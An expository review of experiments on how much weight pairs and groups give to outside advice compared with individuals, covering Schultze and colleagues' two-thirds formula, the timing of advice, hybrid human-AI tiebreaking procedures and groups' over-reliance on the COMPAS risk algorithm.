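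Errors that partners share raise the weight their adviser deserves above a third only if the adviser doesn't share them too. Minson and Mueller therefore need to show more than a correlation between partners' errors, because the advisers in their experiment were other participants, who had presumably picked up many of the same misconceptions about the United States. Talking before writing anything down could well create errors that only the partners share, if the first number someone mentions pulls both partners toward it. The accuracy comparison is evidence of this effect, unlike the 52.9% figure.

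An adviser who shares even more of the group's errors can deserve no weight at all. Suppose the pair has an error variance of 0.75 and the adviser has a variance of 1. If their errors have a covariance of 0.75, the adviser in effect repeats the pair's mistakes and adds some more, so the best weight is zero. With a much better adviser (T = 0.25), shared error raises the best weight instead. At a covariance of 0.25, the pair has all of the adviser's errors plus its own, and should simply adopt the advice. Claeskens and colleagues show that at higher covariances than these, the best weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

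Without private estimates, the 2012 data can't show how much of the partners' shared error came from talking. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, describes a similar problem in simulated teams of people and AI agents. When two reviewers agree, the public records can look the same whether they share errors or one copied the other. Keeping private judgements separate makes it possible to tell which happened. Schultze and colleagues later stopped using equal weighting as a general benchmark for pairs, and ran new experiments in which the members of some pairs wrote down their own estimates before they talked.

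## The 2019 replications and a formula for groups of any size

Schultze and colleagues published the new experiments in 2019. The three studies included 194 students working alone and 303 pairs. By then the researchers wanted to know why pairs take less advice than individuals do, and had set aside the question of how much they should take.

Their answer rests on three assumptions. Pairs believe that two people estimate better than one, so they expect an outside opinion to improve their estimate less than it would improve one person's. They don't notice when their own two opinions overlap, for instance because both partners lean the same way or the first number mentioned anchored them both. And they are as reluctant to take advice as people who work alone. If these assumptions are right, then on every kind of question pairs should give advice about two thirds of the weight that individuals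 give it, even where working together hasn't made them more accurate.

### What the three studies varied

Study 1 copied the 2012 experiment closely. The 299 participants worked alone or in dependent pairs, then swapped answer sheets with another individual or pair and revised their estimates. The questions were the nine percentages from 2012, translated into German, and six new ones whose answers had no upper limit, such as the population of Hamburg. Schultze and colleagues used pretests to pick three questions with a small shared error, on which people guess too high about as often as too low, and three with a large shared error, on which nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Two people's answers fell on opposite sides of the truth 49% of the time when the shared error was small and 1% when it was large.

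| Questions in Study 1 | Individuals' weight on advice | Pairs' weight on advice | Individuals' first error | Pairs' first error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine percentages | 0.34 | 0.22 | 15.8 points | 15.8 points |
| Three with small shared error | 0.40 | 0.23 | 56% | 32% |
| Three with large shared error | 0.39 | 0.27 | 282% | 191% |

(Errors on the new questions are a share of the true value, using each judge's median error.)

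On the percentages, pairs were no more accurate than individuals but gave advice only two thirds as much weight. They had a much better reason to discount advice on the questions with a small shared error, where their errors were little more than half as large as individuals' errors.

Pairs also did better on the questions with a large shared error, which Schultze and colleagues hadn't expected. They probably caught some of the wildest guesses through discussion, as pairs had in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*. As in 2012, judges did not reliably give a pair's advice more weight than an individual's.

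Study 2 added independent pairs, whose members each wrote down all their own answers before they talked. Fifty individuals, 50 dependent pairs and 50 independent pairs answered the same fifteen questions. The advice came from 50 individuals in Study 1. Each adviser's answers went to one individual, one dependent pair and one independent pair, so all three kinds of judge saw the same advice. Schultze and colleagues also changed the bonus, because several students in Study 1 had found it frustrating to start with €30 and watch it shrink. Participants now earned 20 cents for every final estimate that was more accurate than average.

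Study 3 had the same three kinds of judge, again 50 of each, but replaced the six questions that had no upper limit with nine others, such as the diameter of the earth and the speed of sound. Most people do fairly well on these, but a few are wildly wrong. Schultze and colleagues hoped that pairs would catch the wild answers by talking, and so be more accurate than the average of two separate people. That would have let the researchers test whether such pairs took even less advice, but pairs were no more accurate than individuals on these questions.

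Pairs took less advice in all three studies:

| | Individuals | Pairs | Two thirds of the individuals' weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Study 1 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Study 2 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Study 3 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

These averages weight every question equally. Schultze and colleagues also report 0.31 for individuals in Study 2, probably because they weighted each type of question equally, but the gap between individuals and pairs is about the same either way. The 2012 finding is therefore well supported, at least for students answering factual questions.

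### Whether pairs notice when two heads are no better

The comparison between independent and dependent pairs matters most for the explanation. If partners can tell how good their joint estimate is, dependent pairs should take more advice, because their first estimates are worse. On the nine percentages, pooled over the three studies, individuals missed the truth by an average of 16.15 points, dependent pairs by 15.28 and independent pairs by 14.19. All three differences were statistically significant. Yet dependent pairs gave advice almost the same weight as independent pairs did, at 0.21 against 0.19 in Study 2 and 0.23 against 0.21 in Study 3.

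Schultze and colleagues infer that people act on a general belief that two heads are better than one and fail to notice when it doesn't hold. This would explain how the 2012 pairs could have reasoned sensibly and still taken too little advice, because they counted themselves as having two opinions when they had something closer to one.

The comparison between dependent and independent pairs is weaker than the pooled errors suggest, though. The pooled average for dependent pairs includes 103 pairs from Study 1, which had no independent pairs, and those 103 were less accurate than the dependent pairs in the other two studies.

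| Average miss on the nine percentages | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Individuals | 15.83 | 17.08 | 15.82 |
| Dependent pairs | 15.81 | 15.18 | 14.28 |
| Independent pairs | none | 15.34 | 13.05 |

In Study 2 the dependent pairs were as accurate as the independent ones, a result that Schultze and colleagues thought might be due to chance. In Study 3 the dependent pairs were less accurate by 1.23 points (p = .041). Averaging only these two studies gives 14.73 for dependent pairs and 14.20 for independent pairs, a gap about half the size of the pooled one. Given how much pairs varied, a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

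How much more advice should the dependent pairs have taken? The formula with a covariance term, from the 2013 dispute, gives a rough answer. If an individual's error variance is 1, the average misses in these two studies imply a variance of about 0.80 for dependent pairs and 0.75 for independent pairs. A variance of 0.75 is what we would get by averaging two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.49. Suppose the adviser's errors have a covariance of 0.49 with each judge's too. Then an individual should give the advice a weight of 0.50, an independent pair 0.33, and a dependent pair

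(0.80 − 0.49) ÷ (0.80 + 1 − 0.98) = 0.38.

Individuals in these studies gave advice about 60% of the weight it deserved. If both kinds of pair had done the same, dependent pairs would have given it a weight of about 0.23 and independent pairs about 0.20. They averaged 0.22 and 0.20, so the pairs may have adjusted about as much as they should have, but the studies were too small to tell. With 50 pairs of each kind per study, the true average weight for dependent pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 below that for independent pairs to 0.05 above it.

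The comparison with individuals is better evidence that pairs don't notice when they have no advantage in accuracy. On the percentages in Study 1 and the new questions in Study 3, pairs were no more accurate than individuals but still took significantly less advice. By the reasoning above, such a pair should give an equally accurate adviser about half the weight. The pairs in Study 1 gave advice a weight of 0.22, while individuals gave it 0.34.

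These results partly supported each side of the 2013 dispute. When talking right away left pairs no better than individuals, the pairs resisted advice too much, as Minson and Mueller had argued. Independent pairs discounted advice about as much as individuals did, as Schultze and colleagues had argued. They now concluded that dependent pairs should take somewhat less advice than individuals but more than independent pairs. Both kinds of pair should have taken far more advice than they did.

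It's also not very surprising that the pairs didn't notice their joint estimates were no better than a single person's, since nobody ever told them the right answers. Pairs who work together for months and see their results might learn.

### How much of the effect confidence explains

Minson and Mueller had argued that pairs take less advice because they feel surer than individuals. The pairs in 2019 were more confident than individuals in every study, by about 0.29 points on the five-point scale. Dependent and independent pairs were about equally confident (2.77 and 2.80 in Study 2, 2.74 and 2.75 in Study 3), even though they differed in accuracy on the percentages in Study 3.

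But this extra confidence accounted for only about 10% of the difference in advice-taking. In the pooled data, each additional point of confidence went with a drop of about 0.03 in the weight on advice. Multiplying that by the 0.29 points of extra confidence gives a drop of roughly 0.01, compared with a total gap of 0.11 between pairs and individuals. The part explained by confidence was statistically significant in Study 1 and in the pooled data, but not in Study 2 or Study 3. The pooled result was barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00003 to 0.023.

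Schultze and colleagues count this as a successful replication of the confidence effect, but accept that other causes probably contribute. The 2011 draft of the original paper attributed the entire difference to confidence, which the new data make very unlikely. Noisy ratings can hide part of an effect, but for confidence to explain the whole gap, each point of confidence would have to lower the weight by about 0.38, more than ten times the drop they measured. Wang and Du's experiment with blurred photographs is still good evidence that a large change in confidence affects how individuals use advice, but the change from having a partner may be too small to matter much.

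This also creates a difficulty for the explanation that Schultze and colleagues prefer. If pairs discount advice because they think their joint estimate is better, we would expect that belief to show up in their confidence ratings. Perhaps it doesn't have to, since two people can feel unsure of their answer and still think a third guess would add little. But no one asked the participants how much they thought a partner improved their estimate, so we can only infer that belief from how far they moved toward the advice.

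The same ratio could arise because both partners must agree to a change, even if they don't believe that two people judge better than one. If each partner alone would revise two answers out of three, and their wishes are independent, the pair revises four out of nine, which is two thirds as many. This explanation also predicts that confidence matters little and that dependent and independent pairs behave alike. A pair that needs agreement should leave more answers completely unchanged, whereas a pair that values advice less could revise just as often but by smaller amounts. The published analyses compare only average weights, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

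### The formula

Because two thirds fitted the pairs so well, Schultze and colleagues proposed a general rule for how much weight a group of N people will give to one adviser:

group's weight = (1 ÷ (N + 1)) × (individual's weight ÷ 0.50)

The first factor is the adviser's equal share, which is one sixth for a group of five plus one adviser. The second factor measures how much individuals discount the same advice. If individuals give it a weight of 0.30 when an equal adviser deserves 0.50, they give it 60% of the weight it deserves. The formula is based on the assumption that a group of any size will do the same. For a group of one, the result is the individual's weight.

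With an individual weight of 0.30, the formula gives 0.60 ÷ 3 = 0.20 for a pair, 0.60 ÷ 6 = 0.10 for a group of five and 0.60 ÷ 9 = 0.07 for a group of eight. So if a committee of eight expects sales of 100 and an outside forecaster says 200, the formula predicts that the committee will move to about 107, while one person with the same starting estimate would move to 130.

The formula's result depends heavily on the individual weight used. The table also includes the overall average from Bailey and colleagues, 0.39, and their figure for advisers described as good, 0.48.

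| Group size | Individual weight 0.30 | Individual weight 0.39 | Individual weight 0.48 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Individuals can give advice even more weight outside the laboratory. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, analyzed a Norwegian television show whose contestants could win up to about $10,000 by estimating quantities such as how far a cow walks in a day. Each contestant could ask for advice three times: from family or friends, from celebrities in the studio, and from the average answer of viewers in their hometown. The 49 contestants gave this advice a mean weight of 0.58. They chose when to ask, faced most of their advisers in person and had a national audience, and it's hard to say which of these made them more receptive. The advice also came from several people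 at once. If contestants had weighted each person's opinion equally with their own, two advisers would have received a combined weight of 0.67 and three would have received 0.75, so the contestants may still have discounted the advice. Before using the formula, one would have to measure how much weight individuals give the same adviser in the same setting.

### How far to trust it

The prediction fits pairs closely. Across the three studies, their average weight differed from it by 0.0004, less than a tenth of a percentage point. This slightly overstates the fit, because pairs fell about a point below the prediction in Studies 1 and 2 and more than a point above it in Study 3, and these errors canceled out. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points below the prediction to 1.1 points above it, but it doesn't account for sampling error in the individuals' averages. The fit is still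 impressive because nothing in the rule was adjusted to match the pairs' data.

However, other rules fit almost as well. Individuals' weights ranged only from 0.29 to 0.36, so it is hard to distinguish a rule that pairs give advice two thirds as much weight as individuals do from a rule that they give it 0.11 less. Subtracting 0.11 predicts weights of 0.25, 0.18 and 0.20 for the pairs, which actually gave 0.23, 0.18 and 0.22. An experiment to distinguish these rules would need some advisers whom individuals nearly ignore and others whom they nearly always follow.

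The formula looks least plausible for a highly trusted adviser. Suppose the adviser is so good that anyone working alone would adopt the advice completely, giving it a weight of 1. The formula then predicts that a group of five will move only a third of the way toward the advice, because the equal share in the formula treats the adviser as one more person of the same ability.

The variance formula suggests a different rule. An individual who gives advice the weight w is acting as if the ratio of the individual's error variance to the adviser's were w ÷ (1 − w). Averaging N people with independent errors divides the group's variance by N, and so divides this ratio by N as well. The group's weight becomes

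w ÷ (w + N × (1 − w)).

This formula predicts weights of 0.22, 0.17 and 0.18 for the 2019 pairs, only about 2 percentage points too low on average. When the individual weight is 0.30, it predicts 0.08 for a group of five, close to the 0.10 from Schultze and colleagues' formula. But if individuals would give an excellent adviser a weight of 0.90, it predicts 0.64 for a group of five, while their formula predicts 0.30. Experiments with advisers of ordinary quality provide very little evidence about which formula is closer to how groups treat an excellent one.

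Extending the formula from two people to eight is also a large step. Schultze and colleagues note that a group of three or more can have a majority and a minority, which a pair can't. A majority could move the group toward the advice, or outvote the one member who wants to follow it. The formula also requires people to adjust quite precisely to the size of their own group, but they adjust poorly to the size of groups that advise them. In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, Mannes (2009) found that people rated larger groups as more accurate but hardly gave their advice more weight. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite similar evidence that judges give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. If people are equally insensitive to the size of their own group, a committee of eight might put about as much weight on advice as a pair does, near 0.20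 instead of the formula's 0.07.

The formula also predicts only an average weight, and a group can reach that average by ignoring most advice and adopting the rest completely. Schultze and colleagues suggest that a pair's behavior might be easier to predict from how its two members take advice when alone, but they didn't test this.

Finally, the participants saw only the adviser's number and couldn't ask for reasons. Schultze and colleagues think that pairs might make better use of a conversation with the adviser than individuals would, because two people can come up with more revealing questions. The field as a whole shares this limit. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 articles in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found that participants in laboratory studies usually work alone, decide within minutes and never meet their anonymous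 advisers. In studies of real organizations, managers usually know their advisers and may take months to decide, but those studies mostly examine whom managers consult and rarely measure how much the advice influences them.

### Later evidence from groups

No published experiment seems to have tested the formula's predicted curve by varying the number of judges from two upward. Later studies have instead tested whether and when groups take less advice than individuals.

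Kim, Lee and Jun (2020), in *Individual and group advice taking in judgmental forecasting*, gave individuals and groups reasonable or unreasonable outside advice while they made forecasts. As in the earlier experiments, groups were more confident than individuals and relied on the advice less. But they were better than individuals at telling good advice from bad, whereas Minson and Mueller's pairs had been no better at this. When participants learned the actual outcomes, and could therefore judge the advice, groups no longer relied on it less than individuals did, and both relied on it less than they had without feedback.

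That last result is a problem for the formula as a general law, since nothing in the formula allows the gap between groups and individuals to close. It also supports the suspicion that groups resist advice partly because they can't see how well they are doing. Kim and colleagues concluded that groups forecast better than individuals in all the conditions they studied except when the advice was known to be consistently reliable. Resisting advice hurts a group most when the adviser is good. Ryang and Whang (2022) ran a similar forecasting comparison in *The Role of External Advice in Forming Individuals and Groups Decision-making Process* and also found that individuals took more advice than groups.

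An older experiment shows that groups don't always stick to their own information more than individuals do. *Who follows the crowd* (Fahr and Irlenbusch, 2011) studied information cascades, in which people choose one after another. Each person has a private clue and can see the earlier choices, so it is sometimes best to ignore the clue and follow the others. Small groups did this more often than individuals. The result doesn't directly contradict the 2019 studies, because the participants were choosing between options based on a clue from the experimenter and had no estimate of their own to defend.

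The pairs in the 2012 and 2019 studies had all agreed on a joint answer before they saw any advice. Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020) predicted that groups with this kind of prior consensus would take less advice than individuals, but that groups without it would sometimes take more.

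## Whether advice arrives before or after the group agrees

Advice can help a committee settle an argument, but once the committee has agreed on a figure, it must reopen the question to use the advice. In *Advice taking by groups*, Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020) tested whether the timing of advice matters by changing the standard experiment so that some pairs saw the advice before they had a joint answer.

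### Agreement before advice

In a study by Larson and colleagues, individuals and pairs answered 15 general-knowledge questions whose answers were percentages, and received advice on them. The researchers required half of the pairs to agree on an estimate before seeing the advice and prevented the other half from doing so.

They expected pairs with a prior consensus to take less advice than individuals, and pairs without one to take more if the two members started with rather different opinions. They also expected judges to discount a group's advice less than an individual's, although the 2012 and 2019 experiments had not found this effect.

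In their abstract, Larson and colleagues report that the results supported most of their five hypotheses, but they don't name the exceptions. They also explain why seeking consensus makes groups resist advice, so the prediction about pairs that had already agreed probably held. It's less certain that pairs that hadn't agreed took more advice than individuals.

The researchers' explanation is cognitive closure, the wish to have a definite answer and stop deliberating. Pairs who must agree have to keep talking until they find an answer both members accept. Once they have one, conflicting advice could reopen the discussion, so they have a motive to dismiss it. This is an interpretation, because the experiment varied whether pairs had agreed, not how much they wanted to be finished.

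A simpler explanation is that advice is more useful to people who disagree. Suppose two partners privately estimate 20% and 60%, the adviser says 50%, and the pair chooses the middle of the three numbers. The pair answers 50%, which gives the advice a weight of 1 when measured from the partners' average of 40%. If the partners had started at 38% and 42%, they would have answered 42%, giving the advice a weight of only 0.2. A pair that follows this rule gives advice more weight when its members disagree, even if neither minds reopening a question. Mercier made a similar point about early advice in a comment on the 2012 experiment, in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*.

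Under the formula that Schultze and colleagues proposed in 2019, a pair that hasn't agreed yet should also weight advice about two thirds as much as an individual does, because it still has two opinions. If such pairs take more advice than individuals, as predicted, the formula applies only to groups that have already agreed.

### Judges who cannot form an opinion first

An individual can form an opinion before seeing advice, much as a group can reach a consensus before seeing it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested what happens when individuals can't form an opinion first. In their first study, 67 undergraduates estimated the calories in twenty foods. About half saw each food's name, wrote down an estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. The rest, who were "blindfolded", saw a letter in place of the name, along with six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

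The students who knew the food started with a mean error of 91 calories, which the advice reduced to 76. The blindfolded students had a mean error of 66. Those who knew the food kept their first answer 52.5% of the time, while the blindfolded students gave the six estimates more equal weight. A plain average of the six estimates was more accurate than either group, with an error of 55.

In a second study, nobody had to write down a first estimate, so the two conditions differed only in whether participants knew the food. The results hardly changed. People who know the question seem to form an opinion whether or not anyone asks for one. So even if a chair stops a committee from agreeing before it sees advice, its members may already have made up their minds.

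| | Mean error, food known | Mean error, food hidden | Confidence, food known | Confidence, food hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Study 1 | 76.2 | 66.0 | 56% | 47% |
| Study 2 | 76.0 | 66.1 | 56% | 48% |
| Study 3 | 78.2 | 63.9 | 58% | 44% |

(Errors are in calories. Confidence is how likely participants thought it that their estimate was within 15% of the truth.)

In the third study, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel let the blindfolded participants answer using only the advice, then told them what the food was and let them revise. The participants changed about 80% of their answers, and their confidence rose from 44% to 60%. Their accuracy did not improve, but their error of 66 calories was well below the 78 calories of those who had known the food from the start. Seeing the advice first still helped after people used their own knowledge.

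But this benefit depends on having several advisers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel calculated that a single person's estimate missed by 91 calories on average and the average of two people's by 74. With only one adviser, a blindfolded judge can do little except repeat the advice, and would miss by about 91. A judge who averaged the advice with an equally good opinion of their own would miss by about 74. Suspending judgement makes sense when the advice comes from many people or from someone far better informed, but otherwise the judge loses a useful opinion.

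It's also hard to hide the question from a committee that has to answer it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel suggest a more practical version, in which the person who combines the opinions has no opinion of their own to defend. They cite a panel of physicians that wrote guidelines on gallbladder surgery. The panel's administrator couldn't express an opinion and combined the members' views with an averaging formula.

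### Early and late advice to teams

The INSEAD working paper *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* describes two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions with an algorithm's help. In the first, the researchers varied whether a team received advice and when. Teams that received advice earlier performed better because they adopted it more readily, but they put less effort into making sense of the problem together and working out how the predictors related to the outcomes.

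The second experiment repeated these findings and also varied the quality of the algorithm. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made the teams perform worse. The researchers attribute this to the teams both relying more on the advice and reasoning less well.

The variance formula for combining two estimates suggests that reliance does most of the immediate damage. Suppose a team's own estimate has an error variance of 1, and that the team gives early advice a weight of 0.6 and late advice 0.3. (These weights are invented for the example.)

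| Algorithm's error variance | Team's final error variance, late advice | Team's final error variance, early advice |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 (much better than the team) | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 1 (as good as the team) | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 4 (much worse than the team) | 0.85 | 1.60 |

At these weights, early advice is better unless the algorithm's error variance is more than about 1.2 times the team's. If early advice also makes the team think less, raising its own error variance from 1 to 1.3, the final error variance with the good algorithm rises only from 0.25 to 0.30, because the team's own estimate gets so little weight. The lost reasoning would do more harm later, if the algorithm were wrong or unavailable. The INSEAD researchers similarly argue that delaying advice helps a team build expertise over the long term.

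Early help doesn't always make a team think less. Yan and Gurkan (2023), in *It depends on the timing*, gave 47 teams of four people 15 minutes to rank five new energy drinks by likely profit. Each member had only some of the relevant facts. A chatbot, which the experimenters secretly controlled, gave the team three important facts in either the first or the second half of the discussion. Teams that got them early scored 8.24 out of 12 on average, compared with 6.54 for the others. (The paper's F value of 38.06 is far too large for these averages, which imply a value near 5, but the difference would still be statistically significant.)

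During the first half, the teams with the chatbot also used more analytical language than the teams still waiting for it, and they later rated their teammates' information as more valuable. Yan and Gurkan think that members followed the chatbot's example of sharing facts. The early teams also had longer to use the three facts. Still, the contrast with INSEAD's teams makes sense, since facts give members something to discuss, while members can adopt a prediction without discussing it.

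Creative work also seems to benefit from early help. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, asked 148 three-person teams to design products in a 40-minute session. Some teams could use a language model during the 15 minutes when they searched for ideas, and others during the next 15, when they chose and developed the best ones. Expert raters scored the creativity of the proposals at an average of 4.88 for the early teams, 4.52 for the late teams and 4.39 for teams without AI. Teams that had the model throughout did no better than the early teams.

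The late teams used the model and largely replaced their own ideas with new ones that they had little time to compare. Only 5% of the text they submitted had existed before the selection stage, compared with 22% for teams without AI. Closure predicts nearly the opposite, but these teams had finished searching without agreeing on a choice, so they had no settled answer to protect. They also knew that the number of proposals would count a little towards their score, which gave them a reason to keep adding more.

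Workplace Insight's *Interruptions may actually improve team decision making, claims study* (2017) describes an experiment by Colin Fisher of University College London in which groups made better decisions when someone interrupted them with advice than when they got the same advice beforehand. The interrupted groups also valued the advice more and shared more critical information after it. The advice was meant to prevent problems in the group's work, and people may not see the point of such advice until they have run into the problem.

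The evidence on individuals is also mixed. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, people watched contestants on the television show *Golden Balls* talk before choosing whether to cooperate, and predicted their choices. An algorithm predicted better than the viewers, who relied on its warnings significantly more when they saw them before the video. But in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed best when the AI's advice came after their own first diagnosis. They examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. Forming an opinion first may help people who have expertise and can see the reasons for the advice, unlike Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's students, who had little expertise and saw only numbers.

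### Keeping human and AI judgements separate

Whether advice comes early or late, someone has to decide how far to trust it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure that avoids this decision. A person and an AI independently answer a yes-or-no question. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also answering independently, breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two answers differ.

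Let p<sub>H</sub> be the chance that a person is right and p<sub>AI</sub> the chance that the AI is right. If all the judgements are independent, the procedure is right with probability

p<sub>H</sub>p<sub>AI</sub> + p<sub>H</sub>(1 − p<sub>AI</sub>)p<sub>H</sub> + (1 − p<sub>H</sub>)p<sub>AI</sub>p<sub>H</sub>.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, the total is 82.6%, better than either alone.

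Berger and colleagues applied this procedure to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. In all ten, it was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points. It was also more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who received explanations from the AI, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

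The advantage comes from how each method handles disagreements. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in 21% of all cases and the person in 13%. People who received the AI's advice switched to it in only 34% of the cases where it was right, but they kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The independent tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, and rejected its answer in just 47% of those where it was wrong. Multiplying these figures gives a rough count of the disagreements that each method gets right:

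| Out of every 100 cases | AI right, person wrong (21) | AI wrong, person right (13) | Total right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person decides after seeing the advice | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Always follow the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

By this count, the procedure does about as well as copying the AI. In some datasets it did better than copying, and in others it only narrowed the gap between advised people and the AI. Much of its advantage therefore comes from giving an accurate AI more influence than advised people would give it. Copying would do that too, but under the procedure every final answer has the support of at least one person.

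The procedure's advantage also depends on the AI being fairly accurate. The procedure was about 10 percentage points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those gaps stayed the same for other AI systems, the procedure would be more accurate overall only if the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. The AI systems in the ten datasets were right 77% of the time.

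Berger and colleagues calculated their results from judgements that people had made separately, so no group used the procedure. A real tiebreaker who knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed might decide differently, especially if they also knew who had given which answer. Two members of the same committee may also make the same errors more often than two strangers would. Using a tiebreaker also takes time, and the procedure needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

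### Which order a group should use

A group can agree before it sees the advice, or see the advice and then discuss it. It can also collect members' private estimates, reveal the advice and then start the discussion, which keeps their judgements separate for as long as possible.

| Order | Tested with groups | Still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, then advice | Pairs take less advice than individuals (2012 and 2019 experiments) | That a wish for closure is the cause |
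| Advice, then discussion | Teams adopt early algorithmic advice more, and a poor algorithm hurts them (*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*) | That the effect comes from the lack of prior consensus |
| Private estimates, then advice, then discussion | Pairs without prior consensus (Larson and colleagues) come closest | That the order makes groups more accurate |

The INSEAD experiments varied when the advice arrived, which isn't quite the same as varying whether the team had agreed. Some teams may have settled on an answer before receiving advice at two minutes, and others may still have been arguing when they received it late. An experiment could separate timing from agreement by giving advice at the same moment to teams that had agreed and teams that hadn't.

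Nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of all three orders, but there is some evidence for parts of the third. Larson and colleagues must have known each partner's opinion to tell how far apart the partners were, so their pairs without prior consensus probably came close to following the third order. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), people in groups of five made private estimates and then discussed the questions until they agreed. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 5,180 people's initial estimates. Discussion can therefore improve a lot on private estimates, although these groups had no outside adviser.

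Private estimates don't seem to make a group give advice more weight if the group still agrees on an answer before it sees the advice. The independent pairs in the 2019 experiments followed that order and gave the advice no more weight than dependent pairs did. If the third order has an advantage, it probably comes from revealing the advice before members have reconciled their different estimates.

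Private estimates would also let a group check how much weight it gave the advice. Suppose four members forecast sales of 90, 100, 110 and 120, and an AI forecasts 155. The members' average is 105, and including the AI's forecast with equal weight raises it to 115. If the group talks and settles on 107, it has moved 2 of the 50 units from the members' average to the AI's forecast. That gives the AI a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.2, and the chair can ask why. Equal weighting is a starting point, because a much more accurate AI should get more than a fifth of the weight.

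The third order could still fail if members defer to the AI as soon as they see its answer. Experiments have found that groups defer to AI advisers in this way and rely on them more than individuals do.

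## Groups advised by AI: experiments that found more reliance

Groups sometimes rely on advice from an AI more than individuals do. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported the first direct comparison. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and groups followed an algorithm's predictions more often than individuals did, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

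### Predicting who will reoffend

Chiang and colleagues recruited 326 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups. Every group started with three members, but 43 groups lost one and carried on as pairs.

For each defendant, participants saw eight facts, such as age, race, criminal record and current charge. They also saw a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk algorithm that several American states have used. The prediction was on the screen from the start, so participants didn't have to form an opinion first. Group members talked in a chatroom and couldn't move on until they had all chosen the same answer.

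Everyone first practiced alone on eight defendants and learned after each one whether that person had reoffended. The algorithm was right about five of the eight (62.5%), and the average participant did about as well (63.1%), so participants had little reason to think the algorithm was better than they were. They then judged six others without feedback, for a bonus of $0.40 per correct answer. These six came from a pool of 30 defendants on which the algorithm was right 56.7% of the time.

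| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reliance (decisions that matched the algorithm) | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Over-reliance (wrong predictions followed) | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Under-reliance (right predictions rejected) | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in accuracy. Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, but were no better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. Individuals followed 63% of its right predictions and 53% of its wrong ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Groups followed 76% and 68%, a gap of 8 points.

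The extra reliance hardly changed accuracy because the algorithm was wrong nearly as often as it was right. At the rates in the table, groups are more accurate than individuals when the algorithm is right more than about 54% of the time, and this one was only just above that threshold. If it had been right 80% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, groups would have been about 7 points more accurate than individuals.

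By one measure, groups were fairer than individuals, even though they relied more on COMPAS, which wrongly predicts reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was less than 2 points. Groups and individuals did not differ reliably on the other fairness measures.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Unlike the pairs in the experiments with human advice, groups were not reliably more confident than individuals overall. But when they correctly rejected a wrong prediction, their confidence averaged 4.09, compared with 3.81 for individuals. This difference was only just significant (p = .047 after correction for multiple comparisons). Only people working alone seemed less sure of themselves whenever they went against the algorithm.

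### The algorithm as starting point and tiebreaker

The chat logs give some idea of how this happened. Many groups began by saying whether they agreed with the algorithm, and some then spent the whole discussion on whether its prediction made sense. In other groups, members formed their own view of the defendant and cited the algorithm to persuade the rest. Some groups never mentioned the algorithm.

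Groups also used the algorithm to end arguments. After a fruitless exchange, one member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." In another group, one member said that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. A second member objected that the defendant had only one earlier offense, committed as a juvenile, and the group overruled the algorithm. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups follow the AI when their members disagree weakly, and reject it when at least one member feels sure it is wrong. This would explain why groups followed the algorithm more but were more confident when they correctly rejected it.

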